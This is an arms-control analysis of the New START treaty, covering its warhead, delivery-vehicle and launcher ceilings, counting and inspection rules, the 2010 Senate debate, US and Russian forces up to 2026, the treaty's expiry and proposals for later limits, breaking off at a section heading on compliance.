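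New START kept SORT's rule that each party chooses its own forces, but brought back the definitions, data exchanges and inspections that SORT lacked. Both governments had reasons to want them. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010), General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, warns that without a treaty the United States would have to guess at Russia's forces and would probably build too much or too little in response. Russia still wanted a formal treaty, and it also wanted to limit delivery vehicles because American missiles had so much room for extra warheads.

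### Why the sublimits did not return

Pifer attributes the lack of sublimits partly to the end of the Cold War, after which neither side felt it needed to influence the makeup of the other's forces. Russia's SS-18 heavy missiles were also wearing out, and the factory that had built them was in Ukraine, so American negotiators saw no reason to use bargaining power to limit them. Russia had also built mobile missiles much more slowly than the United States had once feared.

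The United States also wanted flexibility for its own forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia pressed for looser rules on mobile ICBMs because the old rules affected only Russian forces. American officials now accepted that mobile missiles, which they had once tried to ban, could make the nuclear balance more stable.

Some of these reasons depended on how few missiles Russia was building in 2010. The treaty was to last ten years, with a possible five-year extension, and it would not stop Russia from building heavy missiles again if it had the money and a factory.

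### Three ceilings

Article II of the *New START Treaty* gave the parties seven years to come within three limits.

| Ceiling | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| 700 | Deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers |
| 1,550 | Warheads on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs, and warheads counted for deployed heavy bombers |
| 800 | Deployed and non-deployed ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers |

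The article's second paragraph lets each party decide the makeup of its own forces, as SORT had done.

The ceiling of 1,550 limits the warheads on missiles that are ready to fire. Like SORT, this ceiling alone would let a party keep any number of half-empty missiles and put stored warheads back on them later. The ceiling of 700 on missiles and bombers in service limits how many could take extra warheads.

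New START does not limit the spare missiles a party keeps in storage, but the ceiling of 800 limits the empty silos and other launchers it could load them into. A party with 700 deployed delivery vehicles can have only 100 more launchers and bombers in reserve. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes this ceiling as a guard against "break out", a rapid build-up beyond the treaty's limits.

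The table shows how different items count.

| Item | Towards 700 | Towards 1,550 | Towards 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo holding a missile with three warheads | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Empty silo | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missile in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Submarine with 20 missiles, four warheads on each | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| The same submarine in overhaul, with no missiles | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Nuclear bomber in service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
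| Nuclear bomber at a repair plant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bomber converted to conventional missions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These ceilings left the United States plenty of room to upload warheads onto its missiles. In 2010 the Pentagon planned to keep up to 420 Minuteman IIIs, with one warhead each, and 240 Tridents. With three warheads on every Minuteman and eight on every Trident, those missiles would carry 1,260 + 1,920 = 3,180 warheads. Pifer also thought the United States could exceed 3,000 within months. Russia had little room to do the same because its missiles were already close to full.

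A lower ceiling on delivery vehicles would have narrowed this gap, and in 2009 Russia proposed 500. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that summer that the United States would like 1,100 and that he would be very concerned if the number fell below about the midpoint between the two, which is 800 (quoted in Manzo 2010, *A Contentious New START*). The final figure of 700 was nearer to the Russian position.

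### Counting what the missiles carry

START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. New START instead counts the reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. Each reentry vehicle is a cone that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. One Trident missile can therefore count as three warheads and another on the same submarine as five, and the owner can change those numbers later.

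Counting actual warheads suited the US Navy, which put different numbers of warheads on different Tridents. Under START I's rule, 240 Tridents would have counted as 1,920 warheads, more than New START allowed for the whole American force. A conventional warhead on an ICBM or SLBM counted the same as a nuclear one, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart.

New START also made it easier to take launchers out of the count. Under START I, the United States had to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine before its tubes stopped counting. New START let it disable some tubes and keep others working on the same submarine. The 14 Trident submarines had 336 tubes. Two submarines would normally be in overhaul, leaving 48 tubes empty. The Navy planned to disable four tubes on each of the other 12 submarines, another 48 in total. It could therefore go down to 240 deployed missiles without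 retiring a submarine. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates used this example to explain why the Pentagon, which had recommended 862 delivery vehicles in 2008, could accept 700.

Bombers needed a different rule because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day, and counting actual loads would have given zero. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, however many it can carry. Edward Warner, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, told senators that this balanced the bombers' lack of loaded weapons against their ability to deliver weapons stored nearby. American officials gave Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, another explanation. They said they had wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases.

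### Inspecting one missile at a time

Under START I, inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. New START required them to confirm the exact number on board.

The parties exchange a database every six months with their warhead totals and the location of every missile, launcher and bomber covered by the treaty. Every missile and bomber has a unique identifier, which START I had required only for mobile ICBMs. The owner must report most changes within five days. Before they arrive, inspectors can therefore list what they should find.

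Once the inspectors name the base to inspect, the hosts have an hour to stop moving missiles out of it. The hosts then tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carries. The inspectors choose one missile only after this briefing, and the hosts must show them that it carries the stated number. The hosts may cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors must still be able to count them. If the hosts say that an object on the missile is not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors can check it with radiation detectors.

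Each side could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and another eight to places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites and test ranges. START I had allowed 28 inspections a year, but each new visit to a base combined two of the old kinds of inspection. Russia also had only 35 sites to inspect, half as many as when START I began.

Five Republicans on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected in their minority views that inspecting ten missiles a year would cover only 2 or 3 per cent of the Russian force. They were right that inspectors could not establish the total number of warheads from so small a sample, but random checks can make a large violation risky. If a fraction *f* of missiles carry extra warheads and inspectors choose *n* missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

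| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year (10 missiles) | Chance of discovery in three years (30 missiles) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 18 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 65 per cent | 96 per cent |

In a force of 400 missiles, 2 per cent is eight missiles, and a few extra warheads on each would make little military difference. Extra warheads on 40 missiles would matter more, and inspectors would probably find one of those missiles within a year.

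The formula assumes that inspectors can choose any missile, although some are at sea or on patrol during a visit. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also acknowledged that a discrepancy would be harder to interpret than under START I, which treated a missile with more warheads than its attributed number as a violation. New START allows missiles of the same type to carry different numbers of warheads, so a single wrong figure might be a clerical mistake. The committee expected a pattern to emerge only after several inspections.

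Without START I's limits, some of its monitoring was no longer necessary. Telemetry from missile tests had helped each side check throw-weight and attributed warheads, neither of which New START used. START I had also defined what made a missile a new type, to stop a party from putting several warheads on an existing single-warhead missile. New START has no such rule. It still provides for telemetry exchanges on up to five tests a year, partly because some senators valued them, but the parties exchanged data on one a year. Russia was reluctant to share more because it was testing new missiles while the United States was keeping its old ones.

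American monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant ended because there was no longer a separate limit on mobile missiles to check. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left a factory, so that the United States could watch by satellite.

Verifying a treaty and understanding a rival's forces are different tasks, however. John Foster, a critic quoted by Manzo, pointed out that because New START did not limit the characteristics of new missiles, more telemetry would be very useful if the United States decided to defend its silos. When a party has more freedom to change its forces, the other side's military planners have more to find out, even though inspectors have fewer rules to check.

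### Sixty bombers and 149 heavy missiles

If a party has 60 bombers, they count as 60 warheads, which leaves 1,490 for missiles. The party could lawfully put all 1,490 on 149 heavy ICBMs, ten on each. It would then have 209 delivery vehicles, far below the limit of 700.

The table compares this force with the mix the Pentagon announced in 2014, assuming that the United States used its full allowance of warheads. The 240 submarine missiles would then carry 1,090 warheads, or about 4.5 each.

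| | 149 heavy ICBMs and 60 bombers | 400 single-warhead ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and 60 bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 209 | 700 |
| Warheads under New START | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| Warheads in silos | 1,490 | 400 |
| Warheads needed to attack every silo with two | 298 | 800 |
| Silo warheads lost for each one the attacker uses | 5 | 0.5 |

New START allows both forces, although the heavy missiles would be a far more tempting target in a crisis. START I's old sublimits of 154 heavy missiles and 1,540 warheads would also have allowed the heavy force, which has 149 missiles and 1,490 warheads. Those sublimits had restricted heavy missiles to about a quarter of START I's ceiling of 6,000 warheads. The same share of New START's 1,550 would be about 398 warheads, or 39 missiles. Russia had 104 heavy missiles at the start of 2009, so American negotiators would have had to win a new and much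 lower sublimit. START II's ban would have ruled out the heavy force.

The ceiling of 700 discourages a force made up only of single-warhead missiles. A party with 60 bombers can deploy 640 missiles. If each missile carried one warhead, the party would have 700 counted warheads, including one for each bomber, which is less than half of the 1,550 the treaty allows. To use the full allowance, its missiles must carry an average of 1,490/640, or about 2.3 warheads. The United States could meet this average with single-warhead missiles in silos because it put several warheads on each submarine-launched missile.

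### What the bomber rule left out

Kristensen calculated in March 2010 how New START would count the forces then in service. The United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, including weapons at bomber bases, but they would count as about 1,650. Russia's 2,600 would count as about 1,740. The treaty would leave about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would count as 36 warheads even if the base stored hundreds. Kristensen concluded that either side could deploy more strategic weapons under New START than SORT would have allowed.

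*The “New START” Agreement* (Ford, 2010) puts the American nuclear bomber force at 44 B-52s, which can carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, which can carry 16 each. Together they can carry 880 + 256 = 1,136 weapons, but New START counts these as 60. With another 1,490 warheads on missiles, the United States could lawfully have 2,626. That is 426 more than SORT's upper limit, which, under the American definition, included weapons stored at bomber bases.

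The U.S. State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) described the new warhead ceiling as 30 per cent below SORT's. That comparison is misleading because the counting rule also changed. New START counts each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it carries. One possible American force of 2,200 under SORT had 1,652 warheads on missiles and 548 bomber weapons. If 60 bombers carried those weapons, the force would count as 1,712 under New START. The United States could then meet the ceiling of 1,550 by removing 162 missile warheads, about 7 per cent of the original force.

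Freedom to mix also let a party use the bomber discount to deploy more missile warheads. Counting those 548 bomber weapons in full would have left only 1,002 of the 1,550 warheads for missiles, while the one-warhead rule left 1,490. START I also discounted bombers, but its separate ceiling of 4,900 missile warheads limited how much of the saved space a party could use for missiles.

Ford was not alarmed by the possible increase and cared more about transparency than about totals. The administration defended the discount by citing the long-standing American view that bombers are too slow for a surprise attack. That view supports counting bomber weapons leniently, but it does not justify the extra room for missile warheads, which arrive much faster. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had chosen one warhead per bomber instead of 10, as START I did for American cruise-missile bombers, or 12,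 a typical load. At 12 each, 60 bombers would have counted as 720 warheads, leaving 830 for missiles.

### The Senate debate of 2010

The five dissenting Republicans, Senators Risch, DeMint, Barrasso, Wicker and Inhofe, called New START's limits "porous". They expected Russia to have well over 2,000 actual deployed warheads within ten years, because the treaty undercounted bomber weapons and did not count cruise missiles at sea. They complained that New START had "abandoned many limitations on strategic nuclear weapons" and would not restrain a Russian build-up. They also thought only the United States would have to eliminate any delivery vehicles or launchers.

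Their main worry about mobile ICBMs was verification. Without monitors at Votkinsk or full access to telemetry, the United States would know less about how many missiles Russia was making and what they could do. They did not argue in their statement that heavy or MIRVed ICBMs would make a crisis more dangerous, though this had been the main American argument for sublimits from the 1970s to START II. They were more concerned with how many weapons Russia could have and how well the United States could count them.

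Other critics thought Russia might escape the limits by putting ICBMs on trains, because the treaty's protocol defines a mobile launcher as "self-propelled" and a railway car is not. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee answered that START I had needed a definition covering trains because it had a sublimit on mobile missiles. New START counts all ICBM launchers alike, so a missile on a train would count even if its launcher didn't meet the definition of a mobile launcher. The definition did affect notifications and inspections, and the committee proposed a formal understanding that the parties would settle those rules if either built a rail-based system.

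The administration answered fears of a larger Russian force mainly by arguing that American submarines would survive an attack. Gates wrote to the committee that Russian warheads above the treaty's limits would have "little or no effect" on the American ability to retaliate. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia had, and extra warheads would reduce the survival of American ICBMs only marginally. James Miller, a Pentagon official, told senators that this would hold even if Russia cheated on a large scale.

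Senator John McCain asked General Chilton, "what's the point in having a treaty?" if cheating had no consequences. The strategist Keith Payne objected that being able to devastate Russia in return was not enough, because every administration since the 1960s had also wanted flexible and resilient forces. Manzo thought the two sides were talking past each other, with officials describing how well prepared the United States was and critics taking this as indifference to violations.

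Gates and Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also defended the lower totals, saying the Pentagon's review had found that deterrence would remain stable with fewer delivery vehicles. Mullen added that this assumed matching Russian reductions. The arithmetic of an attack on missile silos supports their view. Firing two warheads at each of 400 American silos would use 800 Russian warheads, more than half of New START's allowance, to destroy 400 American warheads. Under START I's ceiling of 4,900 missile warheads, the same attack would have used about a sixth of Russia's allowance, and each Minuteman it destroyed could have carried three warheads.

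These replies address the danger of a Russian first strike well, but not whether Russia would feel safe in a crisis. If Russia kept most of its warheads in a few silos, its leaders might launch on warning for fear of losing them, however many American submarines survived. Biden, now vice president in the administration defending New START, had raised this problem about SORT in 2002. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia keeps few submarines at sea and relies on mobile ICBMs for survival, so removing the limits on those missiles may have made the balance more stable, although Russia was equally free to put its warheads in silos.

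The committee approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4 in September, and the full Senate by 71 to 26 on 22 December 2010. In the final debate, senators proposed amendments on missile defence and shorter-range nuclear weapons. Some had insisted on a commitment to modernise American nuclear forces, for which the administration planned to spend $180 billion over ten years.

### From entry into force to the deadline

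The table gives the totals that the two governments reported in February 2011, when the treaty took effect, and on 5 February 2018, when its limits began to apply.

| | Ceiling | United States, 2011 | United States, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

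In 2011 the United States was above all three ceilings. It had to remove 250 warheads, 182 deployed delivery vehicles and 324 launchers and bombers from the count. Russia was already under the ceilings on warheads and deployed delivery vehicles, and had to remove only 65 launchers or bombers. The dissenting senators had correctly said that the United States would have to make most of the cuts, though Russia was not already below the launcher limit, as they had claimed. By 2018 the American warhead count had fallen by 25 per cent and the Russian count by 6 per cent, and Russia had six more deployed delivery vehicles than in 2011.

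Russia's warhead total rose to 1,796 in September 2016, 246 above the coming limit, because Russia was deploying new MIRVed missiles faster than it retired old ones. The limit did not yet apply, but some American analysts suspected that Russia would leave the treaty. The total then fell to 1,561 in September 2017 and 1,444 by the deadline.

The United States made some of its reductions with equipment it no longer used, including 100 empty silos that the Air Force planned to fill with gravel. The Navy disabled four tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, and the Air Force converted some B-52s to conventional missions. The 2018 figures for deployed forces were also a little lower than planned because some missiles and submarines were out of service for maintenance.

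Each side carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections in each of the treaty's first nine years, including after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. But when the limits took effect in 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently disabled the submarine tubes and converted the B-52s. The treaty let Russia ask for a demonstration but gave it no right to reject the method. If the 56 disabled tubes had still counted, the American total would have been 856 launchers and bombers instead of 800.

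## 2018 to 2026: the forces that free choice produced, and the end of the ceilings

From February 2018 the United States and Russia had to meet the same three ceilings, but the United States put most of its warheads on submarines, while Russia kept about half of its own on land, mainly on mobile missiles. Russia last reported its totals in September 2022 and the United States in 2023, so the table relies on outside estimates from early 2026. The American figures come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and the Russian ones from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

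| Deployed strategic warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs | 400 | 892 |
| of which on heavy missiles | 0 | 200 |
| of which on mobile missiles | 0 | 558 |
| of which on other silo missiles | 400 | 134 |
| On SLBMs | 970 | 704 |
| At bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,670** | **1,796** |

These totals are higher than New START's count would be, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The estimate for Russia is also rough. Its missile warheads alone come to 1,596, which is 46 over the old ceiling, yet *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) says that Russia appears to remain below the limits. The State Department concluded that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly during parts of 2024, but had not exceeded it by a large margin.

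The last official figures, from September 2022, show that the warhead ceiling constrained Russia and the launcher ceiling constrained the United States. Russia had 1,549 counted warheads, one below the limit, on only 540 of the 700 delivery vehicles it could deploy. The United States had 1,420 warheads, 130 below the limit, but its launchers and bombers came to exactly the limit of 800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

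### One warhead in each American silo

The United States has 400 Minuteman IIIs, each with one warhead, and keeps another 50 silos empty but ready for use. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) attributes the single warheads to the danger of a first strike and the pressure it would put on a president to launch on warning. The United States adopted the single-warhead silo missiles that START II would have required, without getting the same from Russia.

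Most of the other American warheads are on the 14 Ohio-class submarines, which carry Trident missiles. Each submarine carries about 90 warheads, an average of four or five per missile. Eight to ten submarines are usually at sea, and four or five of them are in their patrol areas and ready to fire. Together, those four or five carry roughly 360 to 450 warheads. Because their missiles carry different numbers of warheads, the Navy can choose a small or a large strike.

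### Several warheads on each Russian missile

Russia's main ICBM is the Yars, which entered service in 2010 and carries an estimated three warheads. Russia has 180 on mobile launchers and 24 in silos, with 612 warheads between them. If each missile carried one warhead, as START II would have required, Russia would need another 408 missiles to carry the same number.

Kristensen and colleagues link Russia's modernisation to its wish for parity with the United States and for prestige. They also mention its weaker conventional forces and its long-standing fear that American missile defences could one day stop a retaliatory strike. Putting several warheads on each missile helps Russia both maintain parity and overcome missile defences.

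Russia is now replacing its remaining single-warhead ICBMs, the Topol-Ms, with Yars. It deployed 78 Topol-Ms, and replacing all of them with three-warhead missiles would add 156 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues write that the change could add several hundred, which looks too high.

About 40 of the heavy SS-18s remain, and Russia presumably loads each with five warheads instead of ten to stay within New START's warhead limit. START I had banned reducing the number of warheads on heavy missiles in this way. Their replacement, the Sarmat, can also carry about ten warheads. Russia planned to introduce it in 2018, but a failed test in September 2024 badly damaged the test silo, and none was on duty in March 2026. On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a successful test, the first known success since April 2022. Russia could eventually deploy Sarmats in 46 silos, with 460 warheads in total.

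Free choice has made the Russian silos more tempting targets than the American ones. An attacker firing two warheads at each of Russia's 126 silos would destroy 334 warheads with 252, or 1.3 for each one used. If the SS-18s carried ten warheads each, the figure would be 2.1. The same attack on the 400 loaded American silos would destroy only 0.5 warheads for each one used. But the larger part of Russia's land-based force is on mobile launchers, which an attacker would have to hit before they dispersed. That protection is incomplete, because unfinished garrisons have forced Russia to park whole brigades on temporary concrete.

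START I's numerical sublimits would not have changed this force. Russia has about 40 heavy missiles and 558 mobile warheads, while START I allowed 154 and 1,100. Sublimits reduced in proportion to New START's lower warhead ceiling would have been about 39 heavy missiles and 284 mobile warheads. The heavy limit would have made almost no difference until the Sarmat arrived. The mobile limit would have cut Russia's mobile force in half and given Russia a reason to move the excess warheads into silos, where they would be easier to destroy. START I's ban on new types of heavy ICBM, which would have covered the Sarmat, and START II's ban on MIRVed ICBMs would have mattered most.

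### How many warheads each side could put back

The United States made many of its cuts by downloading, so it can put back more warheads than Russia can. The American maximums below come from Knox, and the Russian ones from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

| | United States, deployed | United States, possible | Russia, deployed | Russia, possible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | 200 | 586 | Days to weeks |
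| SLBMs | 970 | 1,920 | 704 | 928 | Months |
| ICBMs | 400 | 800 | 892 | 1,092 | Years |
| **Total** | **1,670** | **3,500** | **1,796** | **2,606** | |

The United States could more than double its deployed force, while Russia could increase its own by 45 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues put the Russian increase at up to 60 per cent, but that figure dates from 2023. The gap is wider for missiles alone, to which the United States could add 1,350 warheads and Russia 424. Almost half of the Russian increase would come from loading the SS-18s to capacity.

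The quickest increase, moving hundreds of weapons from central storage to bomber bases, would not have broken New START. Submarines take longer because crews must reload them between patrols, and the whole American fleet would need about six months. ICBMs are slowest. The Air Force would have to work through the silos with a limited number of trained people, and at least some Minuteman IIIs would need a new platform to hold several warheads, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Knox calls this the most dangerous option as well as the slowest. With 800 warheads in 400 silos, an attacker would destroy one warhead for each one it used, twice the current ratio.

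The United States could also restore the 56 submarine tubes it disabled and the 30 B-52s, out of 76, that can no longer carry nuclear weapons, but the supply of warheads is the tighter limit. The 280 working tubes could already carry 2,240 warheads, 320 more than the Navy has available. The nuclear B-52s can carry 20 cruise missiles each, more in total than the stock of about 500. Extra tubes and aircraft would let commanders spread the same weapons more widely, making them harder to destroy, but a larger total would require new warheads.

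Producing new warheads could eventually favour Russia. Knox cites an American intelligence estimate from 2019 that Russia could process thousands of warheads a year, though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity. Some analysts therefore think Russia's potential increase is much larger than the table shows. The United States will miss its target of making 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030. Its capacity for warheads at sea will also shrink as 12 Columbia-class submarines replace the Ohio class. With 16 tubes each, they could carry at most 1,536 warheads in 192 tubes.

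### The expiry and what followed

In February 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START by five years. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal arrangement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal".

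The offer would have kept the ceilings without the definitions or inspections. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, that each government could then decide for itself what counted as a deployed strategic weapon. Lewis's example was the Oreshnik, a Russian missile with several warheads that Moscow classes as intermediate-range but, he thinks, treats as an ICBM when convenient. SORT had also limited a number that the parties never defined, but START I's inspections were still taking place then.

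Lewis and Stein also discussed a press report that American and Russian envoys had agreed by handshake to stay within the limits for six months. American officials denied that any informal agreement existed. Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. After the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way.

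Reports conflict on whether the United States has begun to use its extra room. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), published five days after the expiry, reported that the Navy had started putting more missiles on some submarines. In late September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Both could be partly right, because the Navy could have loaded some missiles without exceeding New START's limit. At the last count, only 220 of the 280 working submarine tubes held missiles, and the United States was 38 delivery vehicles below the limit. Without a data exchange, outsiders have little way to tell.

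Congress authorised the Air Force to make its converted B-52s nuclear-capable again once New START expired, but did not require it to. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force has said it could do so, and could put several warheads on its ICBMs, if ordered to. In 2023, a commission set up by Congress had recommended planning for both steps, along with reopening the submarine tubes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* reports that Congress now requires annual briefings on those recommendations.

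A Pentagon strategy review could weaken the argument for expansion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes plans to put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can strike. That task requires more American warheads whenever Russia or China adds missiles, so dropping it would remove one reason for uploading. The review would also give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role, and some congressional staff oppose the reduced emphasis on strategic forces.

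On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders on nuclear weapons. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their "Declaration toward Peace" contained no arms reductions and no timetable for negotiations, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026).

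### One ceiling for every warhead

New START left out most of the warheads that now worry each government. Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, for shorter-range weapons, while the United States has about 200. The United States has about 1,830 strategic warheads in reserve, compared with Russia's 810. An equal limit on non-strategic warheads alone would fall almost entirely on Russia, and an equal limit on reserves would fall mainly on the United States, so neither government has much reason to accept the limit that would affect it more.

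A single ceiling on all warheads would cover both categories and let each party decide where to cut. Steven Pifer and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution proposed a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads per party in 2012. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year if the United States did the same, but the two governments could not agree on definitions and verification.

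Under a ceiling of 3,000 warheads, for example, the United States would have to give up about 700 of its 3,700 warheads and Russia about 1,400 of its 4,400. Russia could keep all its non-strategic warheads and 1,206 strategic ones, or all its 2,606 strategic warheads and 394 others. The United States could keep its 200 non-strategic warheads and 2,800 strategic ones. Because stored warheads would count, the ceiling would also limit how many warheads either side could upload.

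The same freedom would let Russia give up short-range warheads and keep more strategic ones instead. Pifer and O'Hanlon therefore added a sublimit of 1,000 on deployed strategic warheads, so their plan widened the freedom to mix but still restricted the most dangerous weapons.

Verification would be much harder than under New START. Most of Russia's shorter-range launchers can fire either nuclear or conventional weapons, so inspectors could not work out the number of nuclear warheads by counting launchers. For several years American agencies have estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic warheads, and the gap between those figures is larger than China's whole arsenal. Inspectors would need access to storage sites, but Russia refused to open even the bunkers at its bomber bases during the New START talks.

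### A common launcher ceiling for three countries

China makes an equal warhead limit harder still. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, perhaps 34 of them deployed. Under a treaty with New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its arsenal and deploy all of it. A ceiling near China's present level would require the United States and Russia to remove more than a thousand deployed warheads each.

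The three countries are closer in launchers than in warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more ICBM launchers than either of the others, mostly because it has built three large fields of silos. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace have therefore proposed a common ceiling on missile launchers and bombers. Each country could divide its total among silos, mobile launchers, submarines and aircraft. An equal limit would not make China formally inferior, and it would restrict the silo-building that most concerns Washington. Other countries can also count silos in satellite images, whereas China keeps most of its warheads in storage and does not publish their number.

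But a launcher ceiling would not reduce the inequality in warheads. The United States could deploy 3,500 warheads on its about 800 launchers and bombers, while China would have fewer than two warheads per ICBM launcher. Like the SALT limits, the ceiling would encourage MIRVs, and China could lawfully deploy many of them in its new silos.

China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat that condition at Shenzhen. But Trump said that morning that China had responded to his request to stop building by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has.

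## Whether simpler limits made deeper cuts easier

Each treaty after START I set a lower ceiling on warheads than the one before it. The two that entered into force, SORT and New START, also had no sublimits, so simpler limits may have made deeper cuts easier. Freedom to mix could have helped by giving negotiators fewer terms to bargain over, making compliance easier for each side, or leaving less to verify.

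| Treaty | Warhead ceiling | Limits on the mix | Time to negotiate | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 6,000 | Sublimits on missile warheads, heavy missiles and mobile missiles | Nine years | Three years and four months |
| START II | 3,500 | Ban on MIRVed ICBMs, sublimit on SLBM warheads | Five months for the main terms, about a year in all | Never |
| SORT | 2,200 | None | Five months | One year |
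| New START | 1,550 | None | One year | Ten months |

### Fewer terms to bargain over

START I took nine years to negotiate and SORT took five months. It is hard to attribute the difference to sublimits, because START II controlled the makeup of both forces more tightly than START I had, and Bush and Yeltsin still agreed on its main terms in five months. START II and SORT had opposite rules on composition, but the negotiators of both could use START I's definitions, data exchanges and inspections instead of writing new ones.

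Those provisions made up most of START I. Brooks, the last of six chief American negotiators, recalls in *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds* (2021) that the central limits fit on a single page, while the implementing details, mostly on verification, take up several hundred. Conservatives in Washington cared so much about verification that they insisted the presidents sign each of the seven annexes.

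Sublimits did add to the delay. Reagan and Gorbachev settled on 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles in October 1986, but the two governments did not agree on a number for mobile missiles until mid-1990, or for throw-weight until July 1991. During those years they were also arguing about missile defence, cruise missiles at sea, bomber counting and downloading, any of which could have delayed even a treaty without sublimits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took six years to negotiate, although it set the simplest possible limit, zero.

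That last figure comes from *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Rose Gottemoeller at the ACA Annual Meeting* (Gottemoeller, 2010). Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation in the New START talks, says that experience with the earlier treaties "helped enormously with the pace". Many of the experts on both delegations had been START I inspectors and had visited the other side's bases several times. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* reports that the negotiators also reused START I's wording where they could.

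The talks had other advantages. Obama and Medvedev had restricted them to strategic offensive weapons, so Gottemoeller could refuse to negotiate on missile defence, the issue over which the Reykjavik summit had collapsed. START I's expiry date also gave both sides a reason to hurry. Gottemoeller calls this early pressure "absolutely vital" in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*, although the delegations missed the deadline by four months.

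Nobody can say exactly how much time the negotiators saved by building on START I, but an episode Brooks describes suggests it was a lot. With START I about to expire, Gottemoeller, the chief negotiator, proposed that the presidents sign the treaty and its main verification provisions and leave the technical annexes for a later agreement. The White House refused. The annexes were taking so long, even with START I's text to copy from, that she wanted to postpone them.

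Dropping the sublimits didn't make the remaining numbers easy to agree on. The two sides started with proposed limits of 500 and 1,100 delivery vehicles. When the Russians seemed to be stalling, Gottemoeller brought Admiral Mullen to Geneva to meet his Russian counterpart, and Russia began to work seriously on the limits only after that.

Simpler terms may have saved more time after signing. The Senate approved SORT with no votes against, and the Duma approved it within a year of signing. The Duma took seven years to approve START II, partly because that treaty banned MIRVed ICBMs.

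### Cheaper compliance

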